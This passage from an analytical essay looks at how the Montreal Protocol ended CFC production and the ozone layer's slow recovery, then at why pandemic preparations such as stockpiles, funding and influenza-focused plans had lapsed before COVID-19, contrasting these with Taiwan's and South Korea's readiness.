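Historians and participants still disagree about whether regulation or substitutes for CFCs came first, the question that gave Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* its title. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argues in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that governments acted before the harm was certain and before substitutes were ready, and that the treaty's deadlines then gave companies a reason to develop them. As a negotiator, he had some interest in presenting diplomacy as important.

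Maxwell and Briscoe put much more weight on DuPont's commercial interests. CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, because the aerosol ban had left American producers with too many factories and no power to raise prices. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and the need for difficult chemistry and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars would keep most competitors out. A DuPont manager later gave a similar explanation to MIT Sloan Management Review, in *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, saying that "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle."

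Patent expiry is very unlikely to explain DuPont's 1986 decision to turn against CFCs, although the patent explanation is a popular version of this theory. Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, dates the expiry to the 1940s, four decades before that decision.

Profit was a real motive, but it does not easily explain the timing of DuPont's change. CFCs had been a poor business for most of a decade, and during that decade DuPont fought regulation and cut off its own research. Smith also finds that the management was consistent throughout, so new bosses do not explain the change. By 1986, however, the ozone hole had frightened the public, DuPont's own scientists had produced worrying results, and American regulation looked likely whatever the company did. DuPont therefore had good reason to want regulation to cover European producers too. Even then it hoped for a transition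 of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten.

Substitutes for CFC refrigerants existed before the treaty, so Benedick's account is too simple for them. But they were only laboratory candidates until regulation turned them into products. Heckert's explanation was that nobody would buy them while CFCs were on sale. Benedick's account fits circuit boards better, because most of the new cleaning methods came into wide use only after 1987. Many of these methods also came from firms that bought CFCs and had no chemical business to protect, so DuPont's interests are largely irrelevant there.

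Edward Parson's history, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives much of the credit for the later cuts to the technical panels. Companies sent their engineers to the panels because the engineers came back with useful knowledge. The panels' reports gave governments the confidence to bring the deadlines forward, which gave companies a reason to look for more substitutes. This would explain why the treaty's members could move the end of CFC production from 2000 to 1996 after only two years, which few people in 1987 would have expected. The panels did not exist before the treaty, so the ozone hole and DuPont's change of position are more plausible causes of the treaty itself.

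### The world without the cuts

Every country shares the same atmosphere, so researchers need a model to estimate what would have happened without CFC controls. Paul Newman, then at NASA, and colleagues published the best-known estimate in 2009, in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* They used a model in which chemistry, sunlight and winds all affect one another, and assumed that ozone-destroying chemicals would grow by 3% a year from 1974, doubling about every 23 years.

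By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone, and by 2065 it had lost 67%. The ozone hole lasted all year instead of only in spring. In the 2050s ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics also collapsed, because the air there had become cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. By about 2060, summer levels of the ultraviolet light that burns skin had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes, where most Europeans and Americans live.

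Assuming 3% growth is reasonable for the early years, since in the mid-1980s the industry expected growth of several percent a year to continue indefinitely. It is much less reasonable for 2050, because people would surely have reacted long before they had lost half their ozone, and the simulation does not allow for this. The simulation also starts in 1974, so the damage it shows includes what the American aerosol ban prevented. The result is best read as the damage from doing nothing for 90 years, and the treaty's own contribution to preventing it must be smaller.

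Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, ran a shorter simulation that used the actual weather up to 2013, so its results do not depend on guesses about the middle of this century. They found that without the treaty the Antarctic hole would have been about 40% larger by 2013. A deep hole would also have opened over the Arctic, much closer to where people live than the Antarctic one, in the unusually cold spring of 2011. The treaty was then only 26 years old and had already had a large effect, which meets the standard of productive use.

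### The missing CFC-11

Protection also has to continue after people stop paying attention to it. Countries reported almost no production of CFC-11 after 2006, so its atmospheric concentration should have kept falling at a steady or increasing rate. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the fall had slowed by about half after 2012. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, and leaks from old foam could not account for the increase. The most likely explanation was unreported new production.

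The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, soon found factories in China that admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced part of the increase to eastern China, using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. When the wind blew from that region, the air contained more CFC-11 than before. They estimated that the region was releasing about 7,000 tonnes a year more than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise.

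The Chinese government inspected foam makers and closed illegal production sites. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the increase by 2019. The episode lasted about seven years and ended within roughly a year of the increase being made public. It probably delayed the recovery of the ozone layer only slightly, although foam made with the illegal CFC-11 will leak for decades.

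The treaty's reporting system had missed the problem because it depends on what governments report. Atmospheric measurements revealed it. Rigby's team could find the source in eastern China because two stations happened to lie downwind, but could not say where the rest of the increase came from. Large parts of the world still have no such station. At their November 2026 meeting, the treaty's members discussed building more, mainly in the Global South, but could not agree on the arrangements and adopted no decision, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

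### When the ozone layer will recover

The treaty's members have phased out about 99.5% of ozone-destroying chemicals, according to its Secretariat. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly because the CFCs already in the air are long-lived. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if current policies continue. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, which gives these dates, also reports that the harmful chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere have declined by about a third since 2000, relative to their level before the ozone hole.

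The size of the ozone hole in any single year is a poor guide to the recovery. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest in more than two decades, with a maximum loss of ozone more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, covering 10.5 million square miles at its peak. Scientists attribute its size mainly to the weather, since an unusually strong ring of winds kept the air over Antarctica cold. Newman estimates in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 level. By that estimate, the cuts in these chemicals made the hole about 9% to 16% smaller than it would have been in the same weather.

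A gap in the original treaty may now delay the recovery. The members never restricted CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use up as feedstocks, the raw materials for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) report in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that the members assumed only about 0.5% would escape, but the study's measurements suggest that more does. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) gives the study's estimate of the delay in the mid-latitudes as seven years, with a range of six to eleven, which moves recovery to about 2073. That estimate starts from about 2066, not 2040, so the study measures recovery differently from the 2022 assessment, and only the length of the delay can be applied to the assessment's date. The members discussed the problem in November 2025 but put off a decision, according to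 Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

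## Why had pandemic preparations lapsed before COVID-19?

Lack of money was only one reason preparations had lapsed. Governments cut budgets once an outbreak was over, but they also let supplies run out or expire, and they designed most of their plans for influenza, which the new coronavirus resembled less than they had assumed. The cycle of panic and neglect, in which funding for health security surges during an outbreak and falls afterward, explains the budget cuts fairly well. Commentators usually attribute the other failures to it too, but it does little to explain why the plans focused on influenza.

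Governments had plenty of warning. SARS, an earlier coronavirus, killed nearly 800 people after it emerged in China in 2002. H5N1 bird flu spread across Asia and into Europe in 2005, an H1N1 influenza virus caused a pandemic in 2009, and Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016.

### What the emergency money bought

SARS caused few American cases, and Congress spent only about $16 million on it. Its later emergency laws were much larger.

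| Outbreak | Emergency money from Congress | Main American purchases | What remained in January 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu, from 2005 | About $6 billion | Antiviral drugs, respirators, vaccine factories | The factories, some of the drugs, few respirators |
| H1N1, 2009 | About $7.7 billion | Vaccine against that year's virus | Little |
| Ebola, 2014 | About $5.4 billion | Hospital treatment units, protective clothing, work abroad | Ten regional treatment centres, with funding due to end that spring |

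The Obama administration also created a health security unit in the White House after the Ebola outbreak. The Trump administration largely disbanded it in 2018, according to *The Covid-19 pandemic in the United States*, although officials said they had merged its work into another office.

The steadiest American funding for public health preparedness came after someone posted anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001. Federal spending on state and local public health rose from $67 million to $940 million in a year, according to Trust for America's Health, a group that campaigns for such funding. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of the country's roughly 2,000 public health laboratories, describes how many of them bought equipment and hired staff. *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations* reports that many health departments could not call up staff for an emergency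 or hand out medicines quickly before 2001, but nearly all of them later could.

Funding then shrank slowly. The table combines figures from several federal and independent sources. The state figures are the amounts the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) paid out, while two of the hospital figures are budgets, which are slightly higher than payments.

| Fiscal year | Grants to states, cities and territories | Hospital Preparedness Program |
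|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $918 million | |
| 2003 | | $515 million (budget) |
| 2013 | $584 million | $332 million |
| 2020 | $623 million | $276 million (budget) |
| 2024 | $654 million | $240 million |

The first figure comes from CDC's *State Programs*, the 2013 figures from the Department of Health and Human Services' *FY2013 PHEP Funding*, and the hospital budgets from *Reexamining Health-Care Coalitions in Light of COVID-19*. Relias Media's *Federal funding drops for hospital disaster preparedness* reported that the two programmes together paid out $76 million less in 2014 than in 2013, and that hospitals took the larger cut.

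Yearly figures for individual states show that the decline did not begin immediately. Alabama received $14.9 million in 2002 and $13.0 million in 2007, and between $12.9 million and $15.6 million in each of the years between, according to *Public Health Preparedness*, a federal account of the grants. By 2019 it received $9.7 million, according to Trust for America's Health (2020). Alabama's funding therefore held up for at least five years after the anthrax letters, longer than a panic usually lasts.

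Estimates of how much national preparedness funding fell before COVID-19 range from 28% to 40%, depending largely on the starting year. Inflation made the cuts worse. Trust for America's Health (2023) estimates that the state grants lost about half their value between 2003 and 2023. Local health departments also cut more than 50,000 jobs in the decade after 2008, though many of those jobs didn't involve emergency work.

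New outbreaks could also reduce the standing budget. While Congress argued over Zika funding in 2016, CDC took $44 million from the state grants to pay for its response. Even if Congress repays such money later, a health department cannot easily rehire the people it has let go.

A government may save little by cutting funds for pandemic preparations, as California did. In 2006 Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger's administration began spending more than $200 million on a reserve that included three mobile hospitals, 2,400 ventilators and 50 million respirators. Maintaining it cost no more than $5.8 million a year, about 3% of the purchase price. Governor Jerry Brown's administration stopped paying for maintenance in 2011, when the state had a large deficit, and later gave much of the equipment away. The *Los Angeles Times* and the reporting group Reveal reported this in March 2020, when the state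 badly needed mobile hospitals, ventilators and respirators.

### Did international aid follow the same pattern?

There is no reliable yearly series for aid, but researchers have estimated it for three separate years. Brookings' *Preparing for pandemics such as coronavirus* describes a study of what donors spent on "global functions", meaning work that benefits many countries, such as vaccine research and disease surveillance.

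| Year | Aid for global functions | Share of all health aid |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $5.9 billion | 23% |
| 2015 | $7.3 billion | 29% |
| 2017 | $7.0 billion | 24% |

The researchers conclude that donors panicked after Ebola and then neglected preparation. The fall in the share of health aid going to global functions supports this, but the dollar amounts support it only weakly, because donors kept $1.1 billion of the $1.4 billion increase. The share fell mainly because total health aid grew, from about $25 billion in 2015 to $29 billion in 2017. The researchers do report that donors failed to sustain the part meant for epidemics. But global functions also include much ordinary medical research, so the table is only a rough measure of pandemic preparation. Three years are also too few to establish a cycle of panic and neglect.

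### The American respirators used in 2009

The Strategic National Stockpile is the US government's reserve of medicines and medical supplies. Congress gave it extra money in 2006 to prepare for pandemic influenza. According to a Bloomberg report that The Daily Wire quotes, the money bought 104 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out most airborne particles.

The US national stockpile sent out 85 million N95 masks during the H1N1 pandemic of 2009, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. The manufacturers' trade group, which had an obvious financial interest, urged the government to restock immediately. The Washington Examiner's *Federal stockpile of N95 masks was depleted under Obama and never restocked* reports that a federally backed task force gave the same advice, and it gives the number of masks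 used as 100 million. Neither the Obama nor the Trump administration replaced most of the masks. In March 2020 the stockpile sent out nearly everything useful it had, including about 12 million N95s.

The fullest official explanation is the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned To Respond Effectively* (2023). Congress and HHS kept adding threats for the stockpile to cover, from anthrax and nerve gas to hurricanes and influenza, while its budget stayed roughly flat. The budget was about $600 million a year, according to The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* (2020). The stockpile belonged to CDC until 2018, and the stockpile's managers said they could not ask for more money without taking it from other CDC programmes.

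New drugs made the shortage worse. Another federal office paid for the first supply of many treatments for anthrax, smallpox and similar threats, but the stockpile's budget, which was not growing, then had to cover storing them and replacing them whenever they expired.

The managers responded by giving priority to supplies that nobody could buy quickly. This made sense for a local emergency, when a hospital could order masks from a supplier but not smallpox vaccine. It failed in 2020 because hospitals around the world needed masks at the same time. Hospitals had few masks in reserve because they relied on frequent small deliveries to save on storage.

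Officials had foreseen a mask shortage. Reviews after H1N1 and Ebola had recommended more domestic production. In August 2019, a large federal exercise called Crimson Contagion predicted that an influenza pandemic would exhaust the supply and that other countries would keep their masks for themselves. The report on the exercise came out in January 2020, too late for anyone to act. The group of agencies that was supposed to review the stockpile every year did not meet between 2018 and 2020, so the stockpile's managers were basing purchases on a review of its 2016 contents.

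Replacing the respirators would have helped less than the later criticism implied. Federal health officials estimated in March 2020 that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion respirators in a year, or about 9.6 million a day. At that rate, 12 million would last 30 hours and 100 million would last ten days. Ten more days of supply would have been valuable in New York that spring, and the supply would have lasted longer than that because hospitals were using fewer respirators than the estimate assumed. But the country would still have needed factories to make more.

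The department also lost time after the virus appeared. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. Fortune (2020) reported from federal contracts that the department placed its first bulk order for N95 masks on 12 March, six weeks later, and that large deliveries were not due until the end of April.

### How a stockpile decays

Restocking once, in 2010, would probably not have been enough either, because respirators have a limited shelf life. If a health ministry got money to buy 100 million masks at a dollar each, but none to replace them, the whole stockpile would expire after, say, five years.

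| Years since purchase | Masks in the warehouse | Usable masks without replacements | Usable masks with replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| 4 | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| 6 | 100 million | 0 | 100 million |
| 10 | 100 million | 0 | 100 million |

Masks can expire in storage without the stockpile getting any smaller. The warehouse looks just as full in year six as in year four, and a minister who asks how many masks the country owns will correctly be told "100 million" both times.

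Suppose also that the chance of a pandemic is 3% each year. The chance of at least one in 20 years is then 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. The chance of at least one in the first five years is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. So if a pandemic comes within the 20 years, there is only a 31% chance that the first one comes while the masks are usable. Replacing them every five years would cost an average of $20 million a year. The ministry could avoid much of this cost by selling the older masks to hospitals, which use masks every day, and buying new ones with the proceeds.

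Some supplies still work after their expiry date. In 2020 CDC allowed hospitals to use some expired N95 models because tests had found that most still filtered well, and California released 21 million old respirators it had kept. But straps can deteriorate, and hospitals have little time to test expired masks in an emergency.

### The ventilators that never came

The US government also tried to stockpile cheap ventilators, the machines that breathe for patients who cannot. A hospital ventilator typically cost more than $10,000. In 2010 the government gave Newport Medical Instruments, a small Californian company, a contract of about $6 million to design a portable one for less than $3,000, and hoped to buy as many as 40,000. In March 2020 the *New York Times* reconstructed what happened to the project.

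Newport had working prototypes by 2011. The next year Covidien, a much larger manufacturer that already sold ventilators, bought the company. Covidien then asked for more money, and in 2014 it told officials that it wanted to leave the contract because the project was not profitable enough. The government agreed, though it had not received any machines.

Some officials and competitors suspected that Covidien had bought Newport to protect its more expensive models. Covidien's later owner, Medtronic, denied this and said that the prototype could not have met the government's requirements. The public evidence does not settle which account is right.

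Officials signed a new ventilator contract with Philips in 2014, and regulators approved the design in July 2019. The government ordered 10,000 of the ventilators at about $3,280 each, but none had arrived when the pandemic began. In April 2020 it agreed to pay Philips about $15,000 each for 43,000 ventilators. A House subcommittee later concluded that these were functionally the same as the cheaper model and that the government had overpaid by as much as $500 million. The government cancelled the rest of the order in August 2020.

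Officials identified the need a decade in advance, found the money, and started again when the first attempt failed, so "neglect" describes this case poorly. Their mistake was to depend on one supplier at a time, without a penalty large enough to keep Covidien in the project.

### How France lost its masks

France had about 1.7 billion masks in 2009, including roughly 700 million FFP2s, the European equivalent of N95s. At the start of 2020 it had 117 million surgical masks for adults and no FFP2s. A French Senate inquiry traced the decline in a December 2020 report.

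The two kinds of mask disappeared in different ways. The FFP2s expired, and the state did not replace them. In 2013 the government's national security secretariat had advised that employers, including hospitals, should be responsible for protecting their own staff. This division was defensible, but many hospitals did not build up stocks, and nobody in central government checked whether they had.

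The surgical masks were older and many had no expiry date, so officials kept counting them as part of the stockpile. In 2018, laboratory tests showed that most no longer met the standard, and the public health agency wrote off more than 600 million. Its director warned the health ministry that autumn. The ministry ordered 100 million replacements, although experts advising the agency had suggested the country might need a billion. Contractors were still burning old masks in early 2020.

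The 2009 H1N1 pandemic may have made French officials cautious about spending. The government ordered 94 million doses of vaccine, but the pandemic was mild and only about 8% of the population got vaccinated. Politicians and journalists mocked the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, for waste. By 2020 many of them wished she had still been in charge of the masks.

### Exercise Cygnus and Britain's influenza plans

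In October 2016 about 950 people from the British government, the health service and local emergency services took part in Exercise Cygnus. For three days they responded to an invented influenza pandemic that infected up to half the population and killed between 200,000 and 400,000 people. Public Health England, which ran the exercise, concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

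The report drew 22 lessons, including how to care for people at home when hospitals were full and how local services would manage large numbers of bodies. Officials had finished acting on only eight of them by June 2020, according to evidence given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal were one cause of the delay. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending, found that the Cabinet Office had moved 56 of the 94 staff in its emergency planning team to that work.

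Officials had made some use of the time. They had drafted emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic, and they used it as the basis of the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in four days in March 2020. The country also had a large stock of protective equipment, but no surgical gowns in it. The government's scientific advisers had recommended in June 2019 that gowns be added, but nobody had bought them yet.

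Acting on all 22 lessons would still have left the main gap in Britain's preparations. The first report of the Inquiry, chaired by Heather Hallett, found in July 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy was for influenza and had not been updated since 2011. It assumed that a new virus would inevitably spread, so it focused on coping with the sick and the dead and included little on stopping transmission.

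That assumption made some sense for influenza. People with influenza infect others within a couple of days, which leaves little time to trace their contacts, and antiviral drugs already exist. SARS and MERS, another deadly coronavirus, spread more slowly and had no proven treatment, so doctors had stopped outbreaks by testing and isolating people. Britain had rehearsed a MERS outbreak in February 2016, in Exercise Alice, whose participants discussed quarantine and contact tracing. But the 2019 national risk assessment put the reasonable worst case for a new infectious disease other than influenza at about 200 deaths, compared with 820,000 for influenza. Given those estimates, few officials would have paid for a national testing system.

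The United States made much the same mistake. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that federal exercises over almost two decades had focused on influenza, which doctors expected to recognise by its symptoms, so planners had made no provision for mass testing. But people with COVID-19 could infect others before they felt ill. East Asian governments that had dealt with SARS or MERS, such as Taiwan's and South Korea's, prepared quite differently.

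### What "neglect" covers

The cases call for different remedies, which the single word "neglect" tends to hide.

| What went wrong | Clearest case | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| A government withdrew the money | California's mobile hospitals | A small maintenance budget that is hard to cut |
| Supplies ran out or expired | American respirators, French masks | Regular replacement, and someone who checks the stock |
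| Planners expected another disease | British and American influenza plans | Plans for several ways a disease might spread |

More money would have fixed California's problem immediately. In France, it would have helped only if someone had also been responsible for spending it. In Britain, officials might have spent it on more antiviral drugs. The ventilator contract doesn't fit any of the rows, because the government kept paying but the supplier left.

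Critics of the panic-and-neglect account also argue that spending and formal plans are poor measures of readiness. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an independent ranking of countries' preparations, placed the United States first and Britain second. Both then had high death rates from COVID-19. If the best-prepared countries did so badly, the critics argue, a lack of preparation cannot have been the main problem. A 2023 study in *BMJ Global Health* weakened this argument. Once its researchers included unreported deaths and adjusted for differences in age, countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates, although the United States remained an exception.

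Other critics doubt that governments should be spending much more. Researchers at the University of Leeds argued in *Rational Policy over Panic* (2024) that international agencies had exaggerated the evidence that outbreaks are becoming more frequent, and that new money for pandemics might come at the expense of malaria and tuberculosis, which kill people every year. The money does have other uses, but the history of malaria offers some support for the older account. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, malaria returned 75 times in 61 countries, and Brookings reports that in most cases governments had withdrawn funding once the disease seemed to be under control.

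The political scientist Ashley Fox adds that panic can also do damage, because frightened governments may adopt harsh measures without planning for their effects. She also thinks that memories of SARS and H1N1 gave people a false sense of security in 2020. SARS had died out partly because health workers worked hard to contain it, so this is another example of the preparation paradox.

### What has happened since COVID-19

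COVID-19 produced the largest surge in funding yet. Fan, Kim and colleagues estimate in *Financing the Pandemic Cycle* that international funders spent $91.6 billion on health support for COVID-19 between 2020 and 2023, nearly all of it on the response. They put investment in preparing for the next pandemic at around $10 billion a year.

Governments did create some lasting institutions. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, has helped poorer countries pay for laboratories, surveillance and trained staff since 2022. It awarded about $885 million in its first two rounds, a small part of the yearly funding shortfall, which the World Bank and WHO had estimated at $10.5 billion.

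In May 2025 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. Participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it donated. In return they would get access to samples and genetic data of dangerous viruses. The members left the rules for this exchange to an annex, which they planned to finish by May 2026. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex is adopted, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications, so it does not yet count as productive use.

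The United States took no part in the final negotiations. President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026. His administration also closed the US Agency for International Development, which had paid for disease surveillance in many poorer countries.

At home, the administration told CDC in March 2025 to reclaim about $11.4 billion in COVID-era grants from states and localities, according to Trust for America's Health (2025). The administration's best argument is that some of this money was for an emergency that had ended. But much of it was paying for laboratories and disease monitoring, and some of the grants were due to run until 2027. Healthbeat's *White House calls this 911 era fund wasteful* (2025) reported that the administration also proposed abolishing the Hospital Preparedness Program and released most of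 that year's hospital money nearly three months late.

Congress rejected many of the deeper cuts and kept CDC's budget for 2026 about level, at $9.1 billion. But CDC lost about 3,600 people, or 28% of its workforce, between late 2024 and May 2026, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026). A budget series like the one above would show no lapse in 2026.

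The federal government also does not know what its preparedness grants achieve. It has defined 19 capabilities that states and their health systems should have, such as large-scale testing for a new disease, but GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026) found that it does not collect information on whether these capabilities are in place. In July 2026 a federal panel estimated that medical countermeasures would need another $66.9 billion through 2031, according to the College of American Pathologists' *Federal report highlights public health funding gap* (2026).

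H5N1, the virus that prompted the 2005 spending, has since become a closer threat. American officials confirmed it in dairy cattle in March 2024, and within 18 months it had reached more than 1,000 herds. About 70 Americans caught it from animals in that period, most of them farm workers with mild illness, and one died. The virus had not begun to spread from person to person.

The government had stockpiled a few million doses of older H5N1 vaccines and had promised Moderna more than $700 million to develop one based on messenger RNA, which factories can adapt to a new strain much faster. The administration cancelled the Moderna award in May 2025, and in August it began to wind down 22 other messenger RNA projects worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that these vaccines protected poorly against respiratory infections and that the money would go to other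 methods. Most vaccine researchers disagreed. The older methods, most of which grow the virus in hens' eggs, take months longer to produce a matching vaccine.

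## Which preparations made after earlier outbreaks were still there in 2020?

Taiwan and South Korea still had most of the testing and tracing systems and emergency powers they had created after their own coronavirus outbreaks, and both used them within the first weeks of 2020. They had heard much the same warnings as the countries whose stockpiles and budgets had lapsed, so comparing the two groups gives some idea of how much preparation helped. Funding for SARS vaccines largely ended once the disease disappeared, but work on MERS gave vaccine designers a head start.

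### What Taiwan changed after SARS

SARS reached Taiwan in 2003. Lin, Braund and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan*, count 346 cases and 37 deaths, while Lin, Wu and Wu (2020), in *Reimagining the Administrative State in Times of Global Health Crisis*, give 73 deaths. *Enhancing Data Linkage to Break the Chain of COVID-19 Spread* reports that central and local officials had overlapping powers and that some travellers hid their travel history to escape quarantine.

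Taiwan then amended its disease control law to give the health ministry, and in particular its Centers for Disease Control, the sole power to declare a health emergency. The government also set up a network of designated hospitals, with 1,100 beds in negative-pressure rooms, which keep infected air from leaking out, and 21,000 in ordinary isolation rooms.

On 31 December 2019, the day China reported the Wuhan outbreak to WHO, Taiwanese officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers for symptoms. On 15 January the government put the new disease in a legal category that allowed compulsory quarantine, and on 20 January it opened its central command centre. The same day, airport staff sent a sick woman arriving from Wuhan straight to hospital, and she became Taiwan's first confirmed case. The government barred Wuhan residents on 23 January and all Chinese visitors on 6 February.

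Some of Taiwan's best-known measures were new in 2020.

| What Taiwan used | When it was ready |
|---|---|
| Fever scanners at airports | 2003 |
| Central emergency powers and the hospital network | After SARS |
| A four-hour test for the new virus | 12 January 2020 |
| Travel records linked to health insurance records | Early 2020 |
| Factories making 13 million masks a day, up from 2.4 million | Early March 2020 |

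The insurance database existed mainly to pay doctors, but it covered more than 99% of the population. After officials added travel records, doctors could see whether a patient had recently been in China. In February officials also searched the database for people with severe respiratory illness who had tested negative for influenza. One of the 113 people they found had COVID-19. They traced his contacts and found three infected relatives, one of whom had no symptoms.

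Taiwan would probably have had its insurance system and mask factories without SARS, so only part of its success can be credited to how it used that warning. The border checks, legal powers and isolation beds are better examples of preparations prompted by SARS.

By 18 February Taiwan had found 22 cases and recorded one death, or 0.04 deaths per million people. Its laboratories could test 2,450 samples a day by the end of the month. *How Taiwan prevented the outbreak of COVID-19* (Hwang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) put the total at seven deaths in early June, and it was still seven at the end of November.

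The emergency powers also had a downside. The government tracked people in quarantine through their phones and decided to publish the names of some who had travelled "unnecessarily". The legal scholars Lin and colleagues argue that the government had no legal basis for publishing names and that people had no proper way to appeal.

### South Korea's tests

In May 2015 a businessman came home to South Korea from Bahrain with MERS and visited three hospitals before anyone suspected it. Kim (2022) reports in *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* that five patients caused 153 of the 186 cases that followed. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* gives the number of deaths as 38. Doctors ended the outbreak by isolating infected people, but they needed far more tests to find them faster next time.

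South Korea's disease agency got a 24-hour operations centre with full-time epidemiologists. According to *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea*, new laws required the government to publish the routes infected people had taken, allowed it to compel people to take tests, and gave people in isolation paid leave. The government also created an emergency procedure for approving tests that took one or two weeks instead of several months. Officials first used it in August 2016, for Zika and MERS tests.

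Kim dates South Korea's first approval of a COVID-19 test to 4 February 2020, although *COVID-19 in South Korea* gives 7 February. The country had very few cases on either date. Its laboratories could process more than 15,000 tests a day before the end of February, according to *Public Health Emergency and Crisis Management*.

By 25 February South Korea had tested over 35,000 people and the United States 425, according to figures that Kim quotes from the chair of a congressional committee. That is about 680 people per million in South Korea and 1.3 per million in the United States.

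The United States has had an emergency approval law since 2004 and also approved its first COVID-19 test on 4 February, so having the law was not enough. Kim argues that Congress wrote the American law after the anthrax letters, mainly to get drugs to people quickly, while South Korea wrote its own to get tests from private companies. This probably explains part of the difference. A more immediate cause was that CDC's first test kits were faulty, and most other American laboratories could not easily use their own tests until the rules changed on 29 February. South Korea soon had several manufacturers, so one bad kit would have done much less harm there.

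South Korea and the United States each did best at what its last emergency had required. The Korean procedure covered tests but not new vaccines or drugs. Kim notes that the United States later authorised new COVID-19 vaccines promptly, while South Korea was much slower.

Early death counts are a poor way to compare countries. By the end of February, South Korea had reported fewer than 20 deaths, or under 0.4 per million, despite a large outbreak around a church in Daegu. The United States had reported only one, partly because it was hardly testing anyone.

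South Korea had also left some of its plans unfinished. It had not built the specialised infectious disease hospitals that experts wanted, and its disease agency was still part of the health ministry.

### Vaccine research between outbreaks

*How scientific research reacts to international public health emergencies* shows that the number of papers on SARS peaked at 716 in 2004 and declined continuously over the following 15 years. WHO put SARS and MERS on its list of research priorities in 2017 and 2018, but research on them did not grow relative to other diseases, according to *Scientometric trends for coronaviruses and other emerging viral infections*.

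Research on coronaviruses in general did better. *Collaboration Network and Trends of Global Coronavirus Disease Research* finds that the number of papers fell after 2005 but was stable from 2010 to 2019. *One-year in* reports that output doubled between 2008 and 2018, about as fast as in the rest of biology. The results may differ because the two papers counted different research. *One-year in*, for example, included work on a coronavirus that infects pigs.

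Counts of papers also leave out human trials, the most expensive part of vaccine development. A team in Houston had manufactured a SARS vaccine by 2016 but could not find anyone to pay for a clinical trial. Nobody knows whether that vaccine would have protected people against the new virus, but a trial would at least have provided safety data on a closely related vaccine.

The most useful work came after MERS. A coronavirus uses its spike protein to enter a cell, and the protein changes shape in the process. A vaccine should teach the body to recognise the earlier shape, but the protein on its own easily flips into the later one. In 2017 a team that included Barney Graham of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the structural biologist Jason McLellan published a way to prevent this in the MERS spike. They replaced two of the protein's building blocks with proline, a stiffer one,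 which held the spike in its earlier shape.

The same change worked for the new virus. China released the genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and NIH and the company Moderna had settled on a vaccine design by 13 January. The first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March, 63 days later. NIH's SARS vaccine had taken about 20 months to reach that stage.

The MERS work explains only part of that difference. In 2016, NIH had brought a Zika vaccine to its first volunteer in just over three months, and the MERS work could not have helped there because Zika has no coronavirus spike. Most of the time saved before the first injection therefore came from faster ways of making vaccines. The MERS work gave the designers a spike design they could rely on without months of trial and error, and it probably made the vaccines more effective. Pfizer and BioNTech, Johnson & Johnson and Novavax made the same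 change to the spike. Oxford University and AstraZeneca did not, and their vaccine still protected people, though generally less well than Moderna's and Pfizer's.

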